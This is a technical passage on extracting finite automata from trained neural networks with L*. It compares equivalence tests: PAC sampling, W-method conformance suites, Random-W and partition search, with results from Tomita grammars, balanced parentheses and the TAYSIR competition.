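The two-letter network from the section on membership queries shows how large the effect can be. At a threshold of 0.05, it accepts any number of a's followed by any number of b's. L* starts with a hypothesis that accepts everything, so it is wrong about every word with an a somewhere after a b. Such words make up 99% of uniformly drawn words of length 10, but only 3.8% of those the network generates, so the hypothesis is within ε = 0.05 under the network's distribution but not under the uniform one.

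A reasonable compromise is to mix two distributions, drawing half the words from each. If the disagreement is at most ε under the mixture, it is at most 2ε under each distribution. To get the original guarantee for both, the user has to halve ε, which doubles the sample.

### Sampling trees instead of words

The test needs only outputs, so it also works with other kinds of network and automaton. *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues) used PAC learning to extract probabilistic automata from LSTM and transformer language models. *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, November 2026) applied it to languages with unlimited nesting.

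Da Silva and Yovine extract visibly pushdown grammars. In the languages these grammars describe, every symbol is always opening, closing or neutral, and every opening symbol has a matching closing one. An earlier method, VPL*, learned such grammars from recurrent networks. It answered equivalence queries using random words and an A* search through the network's hidden states, which explores the most promising options first. Da Silva and Yovine replaced this with the sampling test, using the same formula for n(i) but drawing random trees.

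The trees represent nesting. An opening symbol has two branches, one for what it encloses and one that starts with its matching closing symbol. Other symbols have one branch. Every balanced word has exactly one tree of this form, and a version of L* for trees learns an automaton that accepts or rejects these trees.

A randomly drawn tree may be malformed, for example because an opening symbol has no closing partner, and its symbols then often form an unbalanced word. VPL* rejects all malformed trees without running the network. Da Silva and Yovine compared this rule with a new one that gives the learner the network's actual output for every unbalanced word. Both rules reject malformed trees whose words are balanced, because the correctly formed tree for the same word already records the network's output. While using the old rule, Da Silva and Yovine also ran the network on the unbalanced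 words and logged the results without showing them to the learner.

| Target | Unbalanced words accepted, old rule | Unbalanced words accepted, new rule | States, old rule | States, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 visibly pushdown languages | 0 of 24,228 | 0 of 24,228 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| All words | 684 of 684 | 33,478 of 33,478 | 2 | 21 |
| Balanced words, with or without an extra ")" in front | 134 of 708 | 1,777 of 8,576 | 2 | 12 |
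| Transformer trained on balanced parentheses | 33 of 78 | 9,535 of 12,001 | 2 | 53 |

Under the old rule, the learner run on the transformer produced exactly the grammar of balanced parentheses after only 136 membership queries, and the sampling test accepted that grammar. Yet the transformer had accepted 33 of the 78 unbalanced words in the log. The test could not find these errors with any number of samples, because it compared the hypothesis with answers that VPL* had filled in, not with the transformer's own. A PAC guarantee covers only the answers the test compares, so it applies to the network only if the network supplies all of them.

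With the new rule, the learner found thousands more unbalanced words that the transformer accepted, some with too many closing parentheses and some with too many opening ones. The learner's search determined which words it tried, so the proportion accepted does not estimate how often the transformer errs on unbalanced words in general. The 53-state automaton is much harder to read than the two-rule grammar, and da Silva and Yovine do not yet have a method for minimizing the grammars they extract from such automata.

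The experiments show that sampling can replace access to hidden states, but not what is lost by doing so, because Da Silva and Yovine used the sampling test under both rules and did not run the A* search for comparison. Of the 18 targets, 17 were exactly defined languages, so the transformer is the only trained network in the table. A second transformer, which reads words from left to right, rejected every non-empty word they tried. Because transformers are slow to run, they also accepted a weaker guarantee for the transformer, raising ε and δ from the 0.005 used for the exactly defined languages to 0.05, and limited the trees to a depth of five.

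## Testing equivalence with test suites from software engineering

Conformance testing uses the hypothesis L* has built so far to choose which words to test, whereas random sampling draws words from the same distribution whatever the hypothesis.

Engineers developed conformance testing to check a black box, a system they can run but not inspect, against a finite-state specification. In extraction, the network is the black box and the current hypothesis is the specification. The tester uses the hypothesis to compute a test suite, which is a finite list of words, and runs the network on each one. Any word on which the network and the hypothesis disagree is a counterexample.

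No finite test suite can prove equivalence by itself because, as Kruger and colleagues point out, one can always construct a machine that passes every test and still differs from the hypothesis. The W-method avoids this problem by assuming a limit on the number of states in the black box.

### The W-method

M. P. Vasilevskii published the idea in 1973. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, developed it at Bell Laboratories to find mistakes in software designs. The method builds three sets of words, where ε is again the empty word:

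- P covers every transition of the hypothesis. It contains one access word for each state, meaning a word that leads there from the initial state, and every one-letter extension of those access words. The access word for the initial state is ε.
- M contains all words of up to k letters, including ε. The user chooses k.
- W contains ε and enough other suffixes to separate every pair of states. For any two states, the hypothesis accepts some suffix in W from one of them and rejects it from the other.

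The test suite consists of every word pmw, with p from P, m from M and w from W. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) gives a modern statement of the method for DFAs and notes that the automata-learning libraries LearnLib and AALpy both implement it.

The tests include suffixes because a transition can lead to the wrong state even when the network classifies the string read so far correctly. Suppose a network trained on Tomita's fourth grammar (no 000) reads 001 and then behaves as if it had read only a single 0. It correctly accepts 001, and the mistake shows only after the suffix 00, when it wrongly rejects 00100. Chow calls this a transfer error and shows that tests can cover every transition and still miss such an error.

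### Why passing the tests proves equivalence

Suppose the hypothesis has n states and the minimal DFA for the network's language has at most n + k states. If the network and the hypothesis agree on the whole suite, they agree on every word. In the following sketch of Chow's proof, "network states" are the states of that minimal DFA.

1. The suffixes in W separate the n hypothesis states. The network gives the same verdicts, so the access words must lead it to n different states, which W also separates.
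2. Suppose W leaves two other network states together. They are different states, so some longer suffix separates them. Following that suffix from both states eventually leads to a pair that W cannot separate but that one extra letter in front of W can. Each extra letter therefore splits off at least one more group, until no two states are left together. With at most n + k states, k letters are enough, so the suffixes mw separate all network states.
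3. Match each hypothesis state with the network state that its access word reaches. Take a transition from q to q′ on the letter a, and let p be the access word for q. Since pa is in P, the network state after pa agrees with q′ on all the suffixes mw. The network state matched with q′ does too. By step 2 they must be the same state, so the network's transition leads where it should.
4. The network and the hypothesis start in matched states and every letter keeps them matched. Matched states give the same verdict because ε is in W.

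With k = 0, the suite gives L* no new information. For Tomita's fourth grammar, P can be the nine rows of the final observation table and W its three columns. The suite is then the table itself, and the hypothesis already agrees with it. The same is true of any hypothesis L* builds, as long as the tester takes P and W from the table.

Tests with k = 0 were useful to Chow because nobody had yet tested the designs. For a graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs, about 400 tests, averaging four inputs each, revealed eight errors. An equivalence test for L*, however, has to start at k = 1.

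### The size of the suite

With an alphabet of m letters, P has at most 1 + nm words and M has 1 + m + … + mᵏ. For the four-state automaton of Tomita's fourth grammar, k = 2 gives at most 9 · 7 · 3 = 189 tests, of which only 79 are different words.

For balanced parentheses over a 28-symbol alphabet, a hypothesis that handles nesting up to depth two has four states: one for each depth from zero to two, and one that permanently rejects. The suffixes ε, ")" and "))" separate them. P has 1 + 4 · 28 = 113 words. For k = 2, M has 1 + 28 + 784 = 813 words, so there are 113 · 813 · 3 = 275,607 tests.

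| k | Tomita's fourth grammar | Balanced parentheses to depth two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 339 |
| 1 | 81 | 9,831 |
| 2 | 189 | 275,607 |
| 3 | 405 | 7,717,335 |
| 6 | 3,429 | about 169 billion |

For a fixed k, the suite grows only polynomially with the size of the hypothesis. Increasing k by one multiplies the suite's size by roughly the number of symbols in the alphabet.

A small k can still be effective. If the network handles depth three correctly, k = 1 will find a counterexample, because the suite contains ((())), which combines "(((" from P, ")" from M and "))" from W. Uniform sampling finds a word of depth three in only about three in 100,000 draws, even at length 20.

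Other errors need a larger k. The network that wrongly accepts 10001 passes all 405 tests for k = 3, and the word first appears in the suite at k = 4. The minimal DFA for this network has ten states, six more than the hypothesis, so the theorem guarantees a counterexample only for k ≥ 6.

### Choosing k for a network

Chow left the maximum number of states to human judgment, usually based on the design. Muškardin objects that even a good specification doesn't supply this number. A buggy implementation of a ten-state protocol may have more than ten states.

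The limit on the number of states is even harder to justify for a trained network. Peleska (2008) notes that hardware makes every system finite-state, but with a limit so large that equivalence testing becomes impractical. A GRU with 50 hidden values, stored as 32-bit numbers, has at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰ hidden states, or about 10⁴⁸¹, which is a valid limit but too large to be useful. The minimal DFA may have far fewer states, but the extraction is meant to find out how many.

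The target language is also a poor guide to choosing k. To get from the two states of Tomita's first grammar to the 46 that Muškardin extracted, the tester would need k = 44 and about 176 trillion tests. A single misclassified word of length ℓ can add as many as ℓ + 1 states, as 10001 does. So a small k doesn't cover isolated errors on long words, which seem quite likely in a trained network.

Even without any assumption about the network, if the four-state hypothesis for Tomita's fourth grammar passes the test suite with k = 2, then either the hypothesis is correct or any automaton for the network's language has at least seven states.

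### Randomised suites

In practice, testers usually keep the access words and the separating suffixes but choose the middle part at random. Muškardin describes AALpy's version, called Random-W. It makes a fixed number of tests for each state of the hypothesis, and each test consists of the state's access word, a random walk of r letters and one random suffix from W. The number of tests therefore grows with the number of states but does not depend on r.

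For the depth-two hypothesis for balanced parentheses, tests from the deepest state start with "((". With r = 10, the walk has about a 3% chance of containing one "(", a later ")" and otherwise only letters. In a third of those cases the suffix is "))", which completes a balanced word of depth three. So just over 1% of the tests from this state are counterexamples if the network handles depth three correctly. Each counterexample makes the next level easier to reach, because once L* has added a state for depth three, later tests can start from "(((".

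The hypothesis doesn't make 10001 easier to find in this way. Three of the four access words for Tomita's fourth grammar start with 0, so only tests from the initial state can find 10001. The suite never finds it with r = 4, but if r is at least 5 and the tester compares verdicts after every letter, each test from the initial state has a 1 in 32 chance of finding it. With 100 tests per state, the suite then finds it 96% of the time.

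AALpy also has a test that focuses on transitions. The user sets the number of tests, their length and a probability p. At each step, with probability p, the test picks a letter that leaves the hypothesis in its current state. Otherwise it picks one that leads to a different state. This suits balanced parentheses, where only the parentheses should change the state. At depth two with p = 0.2, the test picks "(" 40% of the time, compared with 1 in 28 for a uniform draw. But in a permanently rejecting state, every letter leads back to the same state, so the hypothesis no longer helps choose the next letter.

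Two further tests aim for coverage. One visits every combination of k hypothesis states and ends with a random walk. Here k is the size of the combination, not a limit on extra states. The other generates many random walks and greedily selects those that cover the most combinations of transitions. Tests chosen for coverage may miss Chow's transfer errors, because a test that only passes through a transition may not reveal which state it led to.

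None of these randomised tests has the W-method's guarantee. Muškardin adds that they don't directly allow a PAC guarantee either, because the distribution of test words changes with every hypothesis.

For network protocols, there are some figures on how often such tests miss errors. Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World*, learned models of 596 TLS implementations whose correct automata they knew. After about 2.6 million interactions, the models of 75.9% of the implementations were incorrect. A more exhaustive conformance test raised the total to 14.3 million interactions and still left 32.6% incorrect. They attribute the errors to inadequate conformance testing. The error rates for recurrent networks could be higher or lower, but there is usually no correct automaton to check against.

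### The TAYSIR competition

In 2022, Muškardin and colleagues used hypothesis-guided tests to find counterexamples to automata that other extraction methods had accepted. The following year they entered the same approach in TAYSIR, a competition on extracting simple models from trained networks. Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023) describe the rules and results in *TAYSIR Competition*. More than 40 teams registered and seven submitted models.

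One track had 11 networks that accept or reject sequences, and the other had 10 language models. Participants received each network with its validation data and could submit any kind of model. Half of the score was the error rate, measured against the network's own outputs instead of the correct labels. The other half compared the submitted model's memory use and running time with the network's.

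*Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes the winning entry, which treated each network as a black box and used the validation sequences as extra tests. The black-box approach was convenient because six of the 11 acceptors had no single left-to-right hidden state for a partition test to divide. Five of these were bidirectional, reading each sequence in both directions, and the sixth was a transformer.

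The table gives the results for the acceptors. "Accuracy" is the network's accuracy on its own task, and "error" is how often the extracted DFA disagreed with the network on the organisers' test sequences. The runner-up, Neural-Checker, came from Garat, Iturbide and colleagues (2023), who also used active learning but with PAC-style equivalence queries.

| Task | Training data | Accuracy | Extracted DFA | Error | Runner-up's error |
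|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regular language | 99.8% | 7,708 states | 7.5% | 8.4% |
| 2–5, 7 | Regular languages | 99.8–100% | 8, 9, 5, 5 and 2 states | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | Regular language | 99.7% | 18 states | 0.002% | 0.001% |
| 8 | Enzyme sequences | 73% | no useful structure found | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| 9 | Context-free language | 64% | stopped after 200 rounds | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| 10 | Context-free language | 65% | stopped after 1,500 rounds | 1.5% | 5.2% |
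| 11 | Enzyme sequences | 60% | stopped after 500 rounds | 0.8% | 2.2% |

(Muškardin and colleagues print some of these error rates with a percent sign, but the organisers' results show that they are fractions, so their "0.075%" is 7.5%.)

On tasks 2 to 7, the three leading teams made almost no errors, and memory use decided the ranking. Memory use was a poor measure of the extracted automata, because the submission software alone took up about 120 MB, while a 1,000-state DFA over ten letters takes up 37 kB, according to Muškardin and colleagues.

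The networks in tasks 9 to 11 gave the same answer to most of the test sequences, so the low error rates on these tasks should be compared with that of a constant answer. On task 9, the organisers' baseline was wrong 92.7% of the time and another team's model 7.3% of the time. These sum to exactly 100%, so presumably one model accepted everything and the other rejected everything. By the same reasoning, a constant answer would have had an error rate of 6.8% on task 10 and 29.0% on task 11. The winning automata clearly did better than a constant answer on all three tasks, most of all on task 11. On task 8, the baseline and two other teams had identical error rates of 32.7%, so the winning entry was probably no better than a constant answer.

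Task 1 is the most puzzling failure. The organisers had trained the network on a regular language, which it had learned almost perfectly, so the DFA for that language should match the network on nearly all ordinary test sequences. Muškardin and colleagues suspected a context-free language, because even thousands of states were not enough. Their extracted DFA fitted all 10,000 validation sequences but was wrong on 7.5% of the test sequences. Perhaps the network behaves erratically on the unusual words that L* and the tests use, which would add thousands of states without making the automaton more accurate on ordinary ones.

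Tasks 2 and 6 show a milder form of the same conflict. For task 2, a stronger test led to a ten-state DFA, although the eight-state one already scored perfectly. For task 6, the stronger test found many counterexamples to the 18-state DFA and made the hypothesis much larger. These counterexamples earn no credit in a competition that scores ordinary sequences and rewards simplicity, but they would be useful to someone looking for errors in the network.

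For the language models, Muškardin and colleagues had to turn probabilities into a finite set of outputs. They sorted the outputs for the validation sequences, divided them into 10 to 200 groups of equal size, and replaced each output of the network with the nearest group average. L* or a related algorithm then learned an automaton with one of these averages attached to each state. The automata had between 55 and 1,412 states and scored best on nine of the ten tasks. Neural-Checker scored best on the other.

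For the acceptors, the organisers' baseline was a k-means extraction of the older kind. It was wrong about half the time on tasks 2 to 6, but the organisers had left out the networks on which it worked perfectly, so the comparison with it is less informative than it looks.

### Recent improvements in test selection

With a large alphabet, much of the size of a W-method test suite comes from the middle parts. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) reduces their number by grouping inputs that the system treats alike into classes. The middle parts then need only one input per class, while the transition checks keep the full alphabet. For balanced parentheses, the 26 letters naturally form one class, and "(" and ")" form one each. With k = 2 there are then 13 middle parts instead of 813, and the suite shrinks from 275,607 tests to 4,407. But a network may not treat all the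 letters alike. The transition checks could reveal some of these differences, but they could miss one that only shows up in a state the hypothesis lacks.

The error-aware learning method of Kruger and colleagues instead cuts each test after the first error, which preserves the guarantee if only errors can follow an error. A language model with a probability threshold meets this condition. However, the program would have to report a symbol below the threshold as a separate output, since an ordinary "reject" may only mean that the word is incomplete. Cutting tests this way is unsafe with an ordinary acceptor. For example, a tester who stopped at 1000, assuming that the network rejects everything after 000, would miss 10001.

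Kruger and colleagues also combine several test suites. Their program scores each suite by how often it has produced counterexamples in earlier rounds, and chooses the next suite either at random or by score. If the program stops finding counterexamples, it finishes all the suites, so the combination is as complete as the strongest of them. For a network, one could combine a hypothesis-guided suite with words from the training distribution and use the early rounds to see which produces counterexamples more often.

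Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to nondeterministic automata and to automata with integer weights. Networks with numerical outputs are a natural next case, but their outputs will rarely match an automaton's exactly. A test would therefore have to allow a tolerance, but the proof above relies on exact agreement.

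## Choosing an equivalence test: direct comparisons

Two research groups have run different equivalence tests on the same networks. Weiss and colleagues compared their partition test with random sampling in 2018, and a group at Graz University of Technology later compared both with conformance tests guided by the hypothesis. Each group's test performed best in its own comparison, so the details of the set-up matter.

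### Partition search against random sampling

Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM, each with two layers of hidden size 50, on balanced parentheses until they classified every training word correctly. They then ran L* twice on each network for 400 seconds, once with the partition test and once with a random sampler. Both runs received the same two starter words, and the sampler drew up to 1,000 uniformly random words of each length, shortest first.

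The table shows the counterexamples in order, with the seconds each search took.

| Nesting depth | GRU, partition | GRU, sampling | LSTM, partition | LSTM, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | )) 1.1 | )) 0.4 | )) 1.4 | )) 1.5 |
| 2 | (()) 1.2 | (()i)ma 32.6 | (()) 1.6 | tg(gu()uh) 57.5 |
| 3 | ((())) 2.1 | none | ((())) 3.1 | ((wviw(iac)r)mrsnqqb)iew 231.5 |
| 4 | (((()))) 3.1 | | (((()))) 3.1 | none |
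| 5 to 8 | 3.8, 4.4, 6.6, 9.2 | | 3.4, 4.7, 6.3, 9.2 | |

The first counterexample has only two symbols, so both methods find it almost at once. After that, each hypothesis handles nesting only up to some depth, and L* needs a more deeply nested balanced word to improve it. The partition test found the shortest such word every time and reached depth 8 on both networks after about half a minute of searching in total. It then found one more counterexample for the LSTM and two more for the GRU, one of which was an unbalanced word that the network accepts.

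The sampler reached depth 2 on the GRU and depth 3 on the LSTM. The sampler's last counterexample has 24 symbols, so it had already drawn about 23,000 shorter words without success.

Weiss and colleagues measured how often the final automata agreed with the networks on the training words. With the partition test, agreement was 99.98% for both networks. With sampling, it was 87.12% for the GRU and 94.19% for the LSTM. An automaton that rejected everything would have agreed on 44% and 36% of these words. The difference is visible on the training words because many of them are deeply nested, unlike uniformly random words.

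The email network gave a similar result. In 400 seconds the sampler found nothing beyond the counterexample it had been given, while the partition test found seven more in 26 seconds of searching. Clustering the hidden states, an older approach, also did poorly. With up to 100 clusters, k-means produced automata for balanced parentheses that roughly handled nesting depth 3 but also accepted some unbalanced words.

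The comparison between the partition test and uniform sampling was fair, since both had the same time and starting information. But uniform sampling is a weak baseline on these languages, and Weiss and colleagues did not try a sampler that draws words resembling the training data. They also report results for only one network of each type.

The partition test is hardly needed on easier languages. Sampling alone recovered all seven Tomita grammars in about ten seconds each, while the partition test took less than one second. The sampler is slower partly because it has to draw all its words before it can accept an automaton. Recovering a grammar shows only that the accepted automaton matches the target language, and the network may still differ from both.

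### Conformance tests on the same networks

Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for such differences with conformance tests. Muškardin's thesis gives the full account. The networks had two hidden layers of 50 units and classified all their training and validation words correctly. The group ran L* on each network with three equivalence tests:

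- the partition test, using Weiss and colleagues' original program
- random sampling with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, on words of 4 to 20 letters
- hypothesis-guided tests, mainly Random-W, which goes to a known state, takes a random walk and adds a separating suffix

Each extraction ran for at most 500 seconds. The table gives the number of states in the final automaton and the minimum required for the grammar.

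| Tomita grammar | Needed | Partition | Sampling | Hypothesis-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

Every L* hypothesis is minimal, so if two automata extracted from the same network differ in size, the smaller one must be wrong. This rules out 12 of the 14 automata from the partition and sampling runs. The other two, both for grammar 4, may be right.

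Neither of the losing tests was consistently better than the other. Sampling led to larger automata on grammars 1, 2, 5 and 7, but on grammar 6 the partition test found 67 counterexamples and sampling found six.

Muškardin writes that the partition runs found every counterexample that the networks classify correctly, and found misclassified words only for grammar 6. The automaton sizes don't quite fit this description. The automaton for grammar 7 has two states, which is too few, so unless the figure is a misprint, the partition test stopped before L* had learned the target. The automaton for grammar 5 has one more state than the grammar needs.

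The automaton's size is a reasonable measure of how much of the network's behavior L* has uncovered, but a poor guide to how often the automaton is right on ordinary words. On the first task of the TAYSIR competition, for example, Muškardin's automaton grew from 200 states to 7,708, but its error rate fell by less than 40%.

### Refuting automata that other tests had accepted

Comparing sizes also can't show how hard it would have been to improve on the automaton at which the other test stopped. Muškardin therefore ran hypothesis-guided tests on automata that the partition test or the sampler had accepted. The networks in this experiment had learned balanced parentheses from words of limited nesting depth, for example up to five levels.

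| | Accepted by the partition test | Accepted by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples before acceptance | )) and (()) | dnhugps)bch) and om(a(jvu)) |
| Cost of finding those | 0.34 and 0.16 s | 8 and 2,163 tests |
| Refuted by Random-W with, for example | ((ik()fa)) | ((isr(t)u)) |
| Cost per refuting word | 0.39 to 4.8 s | 15 to 354 tests |
| Refuted by transition-focused tests with, for example | xs(()(())b) | ((()p)) |
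| Cost per refuting word | 0.01 to 0.03 s | 1 to 14 tests |

Muškardin lists 24 counterexamples, 22 of which are balanced words nested at least three levels deep. Both accepted automata evidently handled nesting only to depth 2. The other two counterexamples are unbalanced, so the network probably accepts them by mistake.

The sampler stopped there because balanced words of depth 3 are rare. With its range of lengths, about six draws in a million produce one, so the 6,685 words drawn for the third equivalence query have about a 4% chance of including one. Finding one would take about 170,000 random words on average, compared with 166 tests for Random-W. The sampling guarantee still holds, because a disagreement rate of six in a million is far below ε = 0.001.

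The transition-focused test is even faster, but Muškardin designed it with this language in mind, so Random-W is the fairer comparison for a network whose language is unknown.

The partition result is harder to explain. The same program that reached depth 8 for Weiss and colleagues accepted an automaton of depth 2 here, after half a second of searching. The networks had different training data and the settings may have differed, but neither group has tested which difference mattered. A partition test that works well on one network may still stop early on another for the same language.

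### Tomita's third grammar, round by round

For a network trained on Tomita's third grammar, Muškardin recorded every hypothesis and the number of tests needed to refute it.

| Round | Sampling: states | Tests to refute | Random-W: states | Tests to refute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 33,929 | 5 | 1,428 |
| 4 | 21 | 20,143 | 26 | 11 |
| 5 | 25 | 30,111 | 39 | 124 |
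| 6 | 46 | accepted | 257 | 12 |
| 7 | | | 291 | 4 |
| 8 | | | 316 | 9 |
| 9 | | | 346 | 13 |
| 10 | | | 431 | end of record |

Both runs reach the correct five-state DFA for the grammar in the third round, after a few tests. Refuting that DFA requires a word that the network misclassifies. Random-W needed 1,428 tests to find one, and the sampler needed about 24 times as many.

The gap then widens. Random-W refuted the next six hypotheses with 173 tests in total, while the sampler needed more than 20,000 for each of its next two. Once L* has processed the first misclassified word, the hypothesis contains states for the part of the network's behavior where the mistake occurs. Random-W starts new tests from those states, so it searches close to a known error, while the sampler starts every word from the initial state and reaches the same area only by chance.

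Muškardin saw the same pattern more generally. Ordinary counterexamples usually took several hundred tests to find and the first misclassified word took up to 7,000, but later misclassified words took far fewer. So if conformance testing finds nothing in the first thousand tests after L* has reached the target, it is too early to conclude that the network has no errors.

### Whether the budgets were comparable

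All three tests in the Tomita comparison had a 500-second limit, but they did unequal amounts of work. The partition test and the sampler stop as soon as they accept, which the partition test often does within seconds. The hypothesis-guided runs kept finding counterexamples, so they could keep running. Some of their lead in size may come from this extra work. A fairer design would have let the other two tests use their remaining time on a finer partition or a larger sample.

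The size of the automaton from an unfinished run also depends on when somebody stops the run. The group's code repository, DES-Lab's *Black-Box Extraction of RNN's Input-Output Behaviour via Automata Learning*, includes a comparison on the second Tomita grammar with automata of 3, 8 and 26 states, in which the hypothesis-guided run stopped after ten rounds. The thesis gives 44 states for the same grammar. The repository's introductory example limits L* to three rounds on the third grammar so that users get a small, correct automaton. According to a comment in the code, L* will otherwise find misclassified words.

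With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the sampling formula allows at most 6,685 words at the third query, but the record for Tomita's third grammar shows 33,929. That run must have used stricter settings or counted something other than words. It also ended with 46 states, compared with five for the sampling run on the same grammar in the main comparison. Muškardin repeated the experiments and chose representative runs, so the tables don't show how much the results vary.

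These problems weaken the comparison of sizes more than they weaken the refutations. A word on which the network and an accepted automaton disagree refutes the automaton no matter how unequal the budgets were, and Random-W found such words for balanced parentheses in under five seconds each. But Muškardin did not give the automata from the hypothesis-guided runs to the other two tests, so it remains unclear which disagreements those tests would find that Random-W misses.

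### Choosing a test

No single test is best on every count.

| | Partition | Random sampling | Full W-method | Random-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to hidden states | needed | not needed | not needed | not needed |
| What acceptance establishes | hypothesis matches the current abstraction of the network | disagreement at most ε on the chosen distribution, with confidence 1 − δ | exact equivalence, if the network's minimal DFA has at most k extra states | no formal guarantee |
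| Rare accepted words | can find them quickly, but may stop early | usually misses them, unless the distribution favors them | finds all errors within reach of k | good at finding them near known states |
| Larger alphabet | more steps per region | same sample size, but each word is rarer | suite grows by about the alphabet size for each increase in k | same number of tests, but each walk is less likely to hit the right letters |
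| Counterexamples | short | as long as the words drawn | short for small k | about as long as the random walk |

The first row often determines which test to use, because a partition test can't run on a network that exposes only its verdicts or one that has no left-to-right hidden state.

If the hidden states are available and the network accepts very few words, the partition test is a good place to start. It takes seconds, and its counterexamples are easy to read and short, which gives L* less to process. Weiss and colleagues' counterexample for depth 3 has six symbols, all parentheses, while Random-W's counterexamples to the automaton that the partition test had accepted have between 10 and 22.

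Random sampling makes sense when the user knows what inputs the network will receive and wants a bound on its error rate for them. If those inputs are unknown, Muškardin recommends hypothesis-guided tests instead. They are particularly useful on languages where one wrong letter causes permanent rejection, or where only one exact sequence makes progress, as with a combination lock. Random words rarely get far in such an automaton, but a guided test can start from the furthest state L* has found.

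The full W-method is practical only for small alphabets and small k. Its guarantee also requires an upper bound on the network's number of states, which users can rarely justify.

### Combining tests

da Silva and Yovine point out that evidence from a search is lopsided. In their work on nested languages, a single unbalanced word that the network accepts proves that the network has not learned a language of balanced words, while finding no such word is weaker evidence. The same is true of equivalence tests. One counterexample settles that the hypothesis is wrong, and a passed test shows only that this search didn't find one.

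Passing is weaker evidence than it looks. L* keeps going until its test stops finding errors, so any errors left in the accepted automaton are ones that this test is bad at finding. Running the partition test again with the same partition would add no information, and another uniform sample would probably miss depth 3 again. A different kind of test is much more informative. The automata for balanced parentheses, for example, had passed one test but failed another within seconds.

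Weiss and colleagues already combined two tests when they checked 100 random words before letting the partition search accept. The order keeps the cost down, since the random words are needed only for hypotheses that the partition search can't refute. A fuller sequence might be:

1. Check the hypothesis against the training and validation words, whose network outputs can be stored in advance.
2. Run the partition test, if the hidden states are available.
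3. Run hypothesis-guided tests from every state.
4. Draw a fresh random sample of the size the sampling formula requires.

If any step finds a counterexample, L* builds a new hypothesis and the sequence starts again.

Putting the random sample last preserves its guarantee. The earlier steps only reject hypotheses before the test draws the sample, so the sample is still independent of the hypothesis it checks. Only queries that reach the last step count in the sample-size formula. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first such query requires 5,299 words and the sixth requires 8,765, so the earlier steps reduce the number of words sampled as well as finding more errors.

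A stronger combination makes small automata harder to obtain. For the network trained on Tomita's third grammar, the third hypothesis was the correct five-state DFA, but further testing led to an automaton with hundreds of states. Someone who wants a readable description of what the network mostly does should therefore save the intermediate hypotheses, along with the tests each one passed and the word that refuted it.

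## Using counterexamples and counting queries

When an equivalence test finds a counterexample, the learner must use it to add new states. The rule for doing this determines how many more words the network has to classify. Under Angluin's original rule, that number grows with the length of the counterexample.

### Adding every prefix

Angluin's rule adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to S. A counterexample of length m therefore adds at most m members, and each of them adds one more row for every letter of the alphabet. The closedness and consistency checks then find the new states, without the learner first isolating the part of the word that caused the disagreement.

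Adding every prefix of a counterexample to the table wastes queries. If a counterexample of 50 letters reveals one missing state, the learner still fills in rows for all 50 prefixes and has to extend those rows whenever it adds a column.

### Finding one suffix by binary search

Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire showed in 1993 that the learner needs only one suffix of the counterexample and can find it with a binary search. S then needs only one access word per state.

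Suppose the counterexample w has m letters. For each i from 0 to m, run the hypothesis on the first i letters of w, take the access word sᵢ of the state it reaches, and append the remaining m − i letters of w to sᵢ. This gives m + 1 hybrid words, each of which the network can classify.

- For i = 0, the access word is empty and the hybrid is w itself.
- For i = m, no letters remain and the hybrid is sₘ, the access word of the state where the hypothesis ends. The hypothesis accepts w exactly if the network accepts sₘ.

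The network and the hypothesis classify w differently, so the network's outputs for the first and last hybrids differ. Its output must therefore change between some pair of neighbouring hybrids. Stan and colleagues call such a position a breaking point.

To find a breaking point, the learner starts with two positions that have different verdicts, queries the hybrid halfway between them, and repeats on the half whose ends still differ. Since it starts with the verdicts at both ends, it needs at most ⌈log₂ m⌉ further queries. If there are several breaking points, any of them will do.

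Let a be the letter at the breaking point and v the rest of the word after it. The two neighbouring hybrids are sᵢav and sᵢ₊₁v. The hypothesis has a transition from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ on the letter a because the rows of sᵢa and sᵢ₊₁ were equal. But the network accepts one hybrid and rejects the other, so v separates sᵢa from sᵢ₊₁. Once the learner adds v as a column, their rows no longer match. The row of sᵢa already differed from every other row in S, so the table is no longer closed, and the learner adds sᵢa to S as a new state.

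### The search on 000

Tomita's fourth grammar excludes strings containing 000. When the hypothesis has one state and accepts everything, the teacher returns 000 as a counterexample. The left half of the table shows the hybrids for this hypothesis, which all start from the access word ε.

| i | Letters left | First search: hybrid | Verdict | Second search: hybrid | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
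| 0 | 000 | 000 | − | 000 | − |
| 1 | 00 | 00 | + | 000 | − |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | + | 00 | + |
| 3 | none | ε | + | 0 | + |

The verdict changes between i = 0 and i = 1. The two letters remaining after the change form the new suffix, 00, which separates 0 from ε because the network rejects 000 and accepts 00. The prefix 0 becomes a second state, which 0 and 00 both reach.

Both states accept, so the new hypothesis still accepts every word, including 000. This contradicts the table, where the entry in row 0 and column 00 records that the network rejects 000. Angluin's rule prevents such contradictions by requiring E to contain every suffix of each of its columns. Here E contains 00 but not its suffix 0.

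The learner therefore has to use 000 a second time. In the new hypothesis, the state after one, two or three 0s has the access word 0, which gives the hybrids in the right half of the table. The verdict changes between i = 1 and i = 2, so the new suffix is 0. The column for this suffix separates 00 from 0, and closing the table then adds 000 as the fourth state.

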